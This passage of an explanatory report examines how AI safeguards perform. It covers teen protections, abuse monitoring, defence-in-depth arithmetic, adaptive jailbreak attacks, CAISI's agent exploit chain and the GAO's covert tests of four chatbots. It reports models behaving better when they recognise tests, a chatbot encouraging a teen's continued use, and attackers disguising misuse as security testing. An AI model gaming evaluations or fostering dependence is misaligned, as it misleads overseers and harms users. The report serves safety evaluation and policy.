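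**Parental alerts.** Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each one to a parent's account, and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in explicit terms for up to an hour. The parents' accounts received no alerts. Teen accounts that testers had been using for weeks triggered four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of the disclosure.

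The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on what the teenager has just written. But accounts with more history had usually been linked for longer, and OpenAI told the institute that alerts become available only about three hours after linking. OpenAI argued in a statement to Marketplace, reported in *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the institute had checked with OpenAI beforehand that the features were fully launched, but that doesn't show each new link was working.

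Some of the new accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert, so the delay can't explain every failure. OpenAI employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, and they aim to do so within an hour, an executive told Engadget (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A missing alert could mean that the software flagged nothing, that a reviewer rejected the flag, or that the link wasn't ready, and the test results don't show which. OpenAI's objection also applies only to the parental controls, not to the crisis referral results.

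**Age detection.** Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. The prompts covered subjects such as puberty, middle school and summer camp, and some gave the user's age as 13. ChatGPT's replies sometimes repeated that age correctly, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts into the teen version. The system relies partly on how long an account has existed and how it is used, so a longer test might have had a different result. A parent who saw the replies could reasonably but wrongly assume that the teen protections were on.

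**Human-like behaviour.** The institute ran 168 prompts on two accounts before and after the launch and found that most answers were equivalent, some nearly word for word. ChatGPT named a favourite colour. When a tester said that friends were worried about how much the tester used it, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It refused explicit requests for romantic or sexual role-play, but took the role of a partner when a tester asked, "Are you cheating on me?"

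When testers asked ChatGPT to do their homework, it suggested its tutoring mode, Study mode, in 91% of cases. It then completed the assignment in all 80. A parent can schedule hours in which new chats start in Study mode, but a teenager can leave it by deleting a short prefix from the message. Testers saw two reminders to take a break in nearly 2,000 prompts.

All of the study's testing took place in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the institute did not measure how well its graders agreed. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen features may not have caused the differences. The crisis results are the most convincing because the psychiatrists had set the expected response in advance and the prompts were identical.

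On its site, Common Sense Media lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among the institute's funders, and claims full editorial independence. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) also notes that the group takes money from companies whose products it evaluates. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and the OpenAI Foundation is tied to OpenAI, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

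### Monitoring accounts and counting abuse

Age estimates and parental alerts depend on monitoring use after release. Developers also monitor accounts for deliberate abuse. OpenAI asks developers to send a user identifier with each request, and advises them to create it by hashing the username or email address. A hash function always turns the same input into the same string, and is hard to reverse. If OpenAI detects abuse, it can ask the developer to deal with that one user, which makes it less likely that the whole company will be cut off. For visitors who haven't logged in, a developer can use a session ID. The identifiers are optional, and they don't carry over automatically between sessions or services.

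Hashing email addresses gives only modest privacy, since anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches. A hash also identifies an account rather than a person.

Suspending accounts limits how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, monitoring flags half of the failures, and the service suspends an account at the third flag. Without monitoring, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With monitoring, the chance is about 6% per account, and the attacker would need around 17 accounts to get back to 63%. Requiring a credit card or identity card makes those accounts much harder to get. None of these measures works for an open model that people run on their own computers, because the developer never sees the requests.

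Monitoring has caught serious abuse that a model's own refusals missed. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group split the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretended to be doing defensive security tests. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts, but the group had already broken into a few of its targets. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 abusive networks since February 2024.

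These reports can't show what share of abuse the companies catch, because nobody knows how much goes undetected. If a company bans twice as many accounts as the year before, abuse may have doubled or detection may have improved. The companies also publish only a selection of cases, and probably favor the ones that investigators understood best.

Ecologists have a similar problem with animals they can't see, and estimate the total from the overlap between two separate counts. If one method finds n₁ abusive accounts, an independent method finds n₂, and m accounts appear in both, the total is roughly

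n₁ × n₂ / m

If one method finds 100 abusive accounts, the other finds 80, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 400. Together the two methods would have found 160 and missed 240. A developer could use an automated classifier as one method and a manual check of randomly chosen accounts as the other. The estimate will be too low if both methods tend to miss the same careful abusers, which seems likely.

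Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack showed.

User reports can reveal faults that automated monitoring isn't designed to detect, and OpenAI recommends that a person monitor the reports. But users report only the problems they notice. Someone who believes a false answer has no reason to report it, and the victim of a fraud may never learn that a model wrote the message.

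## How the safeguards perform together

Every safeguard described so far fails some of the time, so developers use several at once. Anthropic "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated", according to a statement in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The case for this approach, called defence in depth, is mostly arithmetic, but it includes an assumption that is easy to miss.

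### Multiplying the failures

Suppose a chatbot has three safeguards: the model's own refusals, a filter on requests and a filter on answers. Each misses 10% of harmful attempts. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Three mediocre safeguards have become one very good one.

Independence means that an attempt that has fooled one safeguard is no more likely than any other to fool the next. Now suppose instead that 2% of attempts get past all three for a shared reason, perhaps because they are in a language that none of the safeguards handles well. On the other 98%, the safeguards fail independently. With n safeguards, the share that gets through is

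s + (1 − s) · q^n

where s is the share of attempts that defeat everything and q is each safeguard's miss rate on the rest. For each safeguard still to miss 10% overall, q has to be about 8.2%.

| Number of safeguards | Gets through if failures are independent | Gets through if 2% defeat them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

With three safeguards, shared failures let through about twenty times as many attempts as independent failures do. Adding a fourth safeguard would barely reduce the total, while cutting shared failures from 2% to 1% would lower the total for three safeguards to about 1.1%.

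Testing each safeguard separately can't reveal which column a product is in, because each safeguard misses 10% in both. The developer has to run the same attempts through all of them and count how often they miss the same ones. For two safeguards that each miss a share p, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If p is 10%, a correlation of only 0.2 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 2.8%. The correlation can also be negative, which is better than independence.

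The 2% is an average over all attempts, but attackers don't choose theirs at random. Somebody who finds one that works can repeat it and share it until the developer notices.

Adding layers of safeguards also adds false alarms. Three filters that each block 1% of harmless requests will together block nearly 3% of them if their mistakes are unrelated.

### Why safeguards fail together

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption for software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran a million test cases. In 1,255 of them, two or more versions failed together, far more than independent failures would produce. Some inputs were harder than others, and programmers working separately got the same ones wrong.

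Different language models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying a filter from a second supplier therefore probably helps less than a developer would hope.

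Safeguards often have more in common than two models from different companies do. A developer may build a filter from a version of the model it guards, so a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the filter. The filter's training examples and the model's refusals may also be based on the same written policy, so neither covers a harm that the policy leaves out. Limits in ordinary software can share a weak point too. OpenAI found that one package service undermined several of the barriers around its agents.

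Some failures happen because no safeguard has the information it needs. If a question has both an innocent use and a criminal one, the model and both filters may all classify it as harmless, and that may be correct based on the text alone. Another filter reading the same text would not help, but information about the user might.

People don't automatically fix this either. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, testers approved nearly all the dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

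Safeguards probably work best together when they work in different ways. A filter that judges meaning and a rule that stops an agent from emailing outsiders are unlikely to fail on the same attempt, since the rule doesn't interpret the text. But this only works for harmful actions, because when the harm is the information in the answer, nearly every available safeguard has to judge text.

### Attackers who adapt

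Multiplying the safeguards' individual failure rates overstates their combined protection if an attacker can find out which one stopped an attempt. Suppose getting past each of three safeguards takes 100 tries on average. An attacker who has to beat all three at once, without knowing which one blocked each attempt, would need about a million tries, while one who could work on them separately would need about 300.

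In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested a layered system, an open model with filters on its inputs and outputs, using a set of clearly dangerous requests. Existing attacks all failed. An attack designed for the layers succeeded on 71% of the requests, and one prepared without access to the target system succeeded on 33%. The filters were simpler than the ones commercial developers use, so these rates don't apply to commercial products. Developers can make attacks harder by giving the same refusal whichever safeguard blocked the request.

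*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reached a similar result for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

### Tests of whole products

Testing a finished product shows how its parts work together. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could browse and act on a user's behalf, by attacking it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws CAISI found. Under certain conditions, these flaws could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user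 had logged in.

CAISI at first thought that the product's other protections made these flaws useless to an attacker. It later found a way to combine the flaws with a weakness in the agent itself, and the complete attack worked about half the time. Someone who reviewed each layer separately would probably have missed this attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how much work an attack takes. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its experts looked for universal jailbreaks, as Anthropic's bounty hunters had, and found one in every system they tested. But the time they needed had risen sharply. For biological misuse, finding one took about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

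A roughly fortyfold increase is a real achievement, and it would stop most people who try something on impulse. But seven hours is only a working day for an expert, and a method takes much less time to copy than to find. The safeguards' protection therefore depends partly on how fast the developer spots and blocks new attacks.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested chatbots in conditions closer to ordinary use. In late 2025 its researchers and journalists from CNN posed as 13-year-old boys who seemed to be planning violence, and talked to ten popular chatbots. According to the group's report, *Killer Apps* (2026), eight usually gave some help, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI usually refused. The testers weren't experts defeating elaborate defences, so the differences probably reflect what each company chose to prevent more than what was technically possible.

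### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published the most widely reported test on 18 November 2026 as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. Its investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring without telling the companies.

The GAO picked the four platforms using survey and web traffic data, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). It randomly assigned two to a scenario about causing mass casualties and two to one about damaging the electrical grid. All four chatbots refused some requests, but investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. The GAO didn't disclose its prompts or which chatbot produced which results.

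GAO investigators checked the information through research, expert consultations and site visits, and judged the plans "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports some mistakes, including a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event, inaccurate maps and overlooked physical barriers. The GAO changed some checks for safety and did not test every instruction. It assessed only whether the information could help someone plan an attack, which is a lower bar than whether the attack would succeed.

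Safeguards outside the model mostly reacted too late to matter. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories after the investigators had seen the information, although the auditors couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

The companies raised several objections, and some are better than others.

Anthropic objected that the GAO had not compared the chatbots with other ways of finding the same information, and so could not measure uplift, the advantage a person gains from the tool. It also objected to comparing platforms tested on different scenarios. The GAO largely conceded these points, agreeing that a controlled comparison would be useful, that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, and that its results couldn't rank the platforms. Anthropic told the GAO it couldn't verify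 the findings, but according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), the company didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting a request's purpose.

OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed from what investigators added. The complaint is fair about the plans, which the investigators assembled partly from outside sources and their own experience. It matters less for judging the safeguards, because the GAO maintains that ChatGPT did supply information someone could use in an attack.

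SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that its moderation varies by account and that the GAO had used paid American accounts, which it considers lower risk. But a subscription is weak evidence of good intentions, since an attacker can buy one.

All four companies also said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI offered some evidence. It reran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on the newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. OpenAI had judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and Astra refused the requests that had led to them.

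The GAO's report mentions no verification of this replay by anyone outside OpenAI. The investigators wrote the requests for an older model and changed their approach when it refused. Astra received a fixed list of those requests, so the investigators couldn't adapt to its refusals. Even if verified, the replay would show only that the old requests work less well on Astra, not how long the same investigators would need to get past it.

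If the three responses were all among the 325, ChatGPT failed by OpenAI's own standard on less than 1% of responses, which would look good on a benchmark. FedScoop reports another count, from a company the GAO didn't name, in which more than 300 prompts led about equally often to harmless answers, refusals and redirections to something safer. Kevin Walsh of the GAO acknowledged that this was "almost showing off their safeguards". The investigators still got what they wanted, because someone who can keep asking needs the safeguards to fail only a few times.

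### What one successful attack can establish

One success is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, so the GAO's four tests show that, in spring 2026, people with some skill and a day to work could get around the safeguards on all four platforms. The tests don't show how often attackers would succeed or how an untrained person would have done. With one success in one test on a platform, the true success rate of attacks there could be almost anything above 2.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The GAO noted that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

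Claims of safety need much more evidence, because an attack nobody has thought of could still succeed after any number of others have failed. Evidence of safety is useful when it includes how many people attacked the system, how skilled they were, how long they spent and whether they could adapt. Anthropic's tests of its weapons classifiers and AISI's measurements of expert time both include some of this information.

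The complaint that the tested versions are old is correct, and it will apply to nearly every careful outside test. The consumer versions available that spring, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), were Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. By November, companies had replaced or updated them. If a new version is always grounds for dismissing results from the old one, outsiders can never show that the current product is unsafe. Testers would need access before release, or a way to repeat their work quickly on each new version.

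Anthropic's objection about the missing comparison is stronger. If ordinary web search gives the same help in the same time, a chatbot's failure adds little danger. To find out, researchers would give similar people the same task and time limit, let only some of them use the chatbot, and compare the results. The same GAO staff couldn't serve as both groups, because they would know more the second time they did the task.

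Chatbots' mistakes are easier to judge when compared with those of other tools. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard to write 30 questions based on recent false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They left fewer false claims completely unchallenged than traditional search results did, while the AI summaries that appear above those results did worse. So a chatbot with web search may be a reasonable place to check a suspicious claim, even though it makes mistakes.

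Thirty questions are too few for fine distinctions, and propaganda is a different problem from weapons. Still, the GAO's result is harder to interpret without a comparison of this kind, and the size of the danger remains uncertain. The safeguards failed either way, because the companies meant them to withhold this kind of help whether or not a search engine would have supplied it.

### Models that recognise tests

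A test also misleads if the model notices that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can recognize tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each was to be an evaluation. Given one random example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the evaluation the higher estimate 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both Gemini and people did better when the transcript involved an agent using tools.

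There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from the user. In tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models that reasoned about being in a test took fewer covert actions, and when the researchers made models less likely to recognise a test, covert actions increased. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at recognising tests.

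Tests can greatly understate how often a model acts harmfully if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 4% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 2%. If it recognises nine in ten, the measured rate is 0.4%, a tenth of the true rate. A developer who saw the rate fall from 2% to 0.4% between versions would think the model had become safer, when it had only become better at recognising tests.

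This kind of error makes a good result less trustworthy than a bad one. The GAO's chatbots supplied the information anyway, so any suspicion that they were being tested didn't stop them. But a model that believes nothing real is at stake may also do things it would otherwise refuse to do. When Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises, they assumed that the targets were fictional.

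Covert testing stops a company from giving the testers special treatment, but it doesn't keep the model from recognizing a test, because the model receives the same text whether or not its developer knows who wrote it. Using real conversations as test material helps more, because they contain less that looks artificial.

### How much to rely on layers

The second *International AI Safety Report* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives qualified support to layering safeguards. It notes that attacks have become harder but that people can still sometimes get harmful answers, and it presents defence in depth as a way to make systems more robust. The evidence supports the modest claim that several safeguards are better than one, but how much better depends on how often they fail together, and developers rarely publish that figure.

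Official warnings became sharper during 2026. In September, a UN scientific panel warned that the traditional model of safety was "unravelling". In November, AISI wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. AISI added that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This is compatible with its finding that attacks on current chatbots take longer, because we can infer little from a human expert's seven hours of work about a future system that looks for gaps in its own safeguards.

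Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think much of this effort is in the wrong place. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary business message whose danger comes from the link and from who sends it to whom. A model that refused to write such messages would be useless for office work. They conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, such as in email scanners and web browsers.

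Walsh came close to the same view when he said that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology". Homeland Security Newswire also argues that how much the GAO's result matters depends on the other defences behind the chatbot. An attacker still has to get materials, avoid notice and carry out the plan. These obstacles are the strongest form of defence in depth because they are much less likely than a second filter to share the chatbot's blind spots.

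But Homeland Security Newswire considers most of those outer defences unfinished, which is a reason not to relax the inner ones yet. Context also matters less for some requests. Hardly anyone legitimately needs detailed instructions for a biological weapon, so a filter can block such requests without knowing who is asking. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about phishing and wrong to the extent that their argument covers such requests.

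If safety depends on the application and its users, certifying the model alone isn't enough to determine whether a product is safe. A model used in two products may need to be tested separately in each.

### Who checks the claims

Nearly all the evidence on layered safeguards comes from the companies that sell them or from outsiders with limited access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims.

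The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises evidence that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, although developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. Independent evaluators have no guaranteed access. Even AISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which doesn't ensure that AISI sees a model before release or that anyone acts when its assessment differs from the company's.

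The committee wants a regulator, separate from AISI, that could demand independent verification and delay or prohibit a release. It also wants developers of high-risk systems to have them reassessed after any material change in capabilities, safeguards or use. Changes in use matter because safety depends on context, and a model that was safe enough in a chat window may not be once it can send email. Reassessment would also address the excuse about old versions, but developers change their products constantly, and someone would have to decide which changes are material.

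The government has not yet gone that far. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham wants an international agreement under which independent experts can check how developers manage risks. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

How much protection layered safeguards provide depends on how often they miss the same attacks. An outside evaluator with access to each safeguard could measure and report this by sending the same attacks through each one separately and then through the whole product. But if the evaluator and the developer use the same public collections of attacks and the same AI judges, they will tend to overlook the same failures, and their agreement will be less reassuring than it looks.
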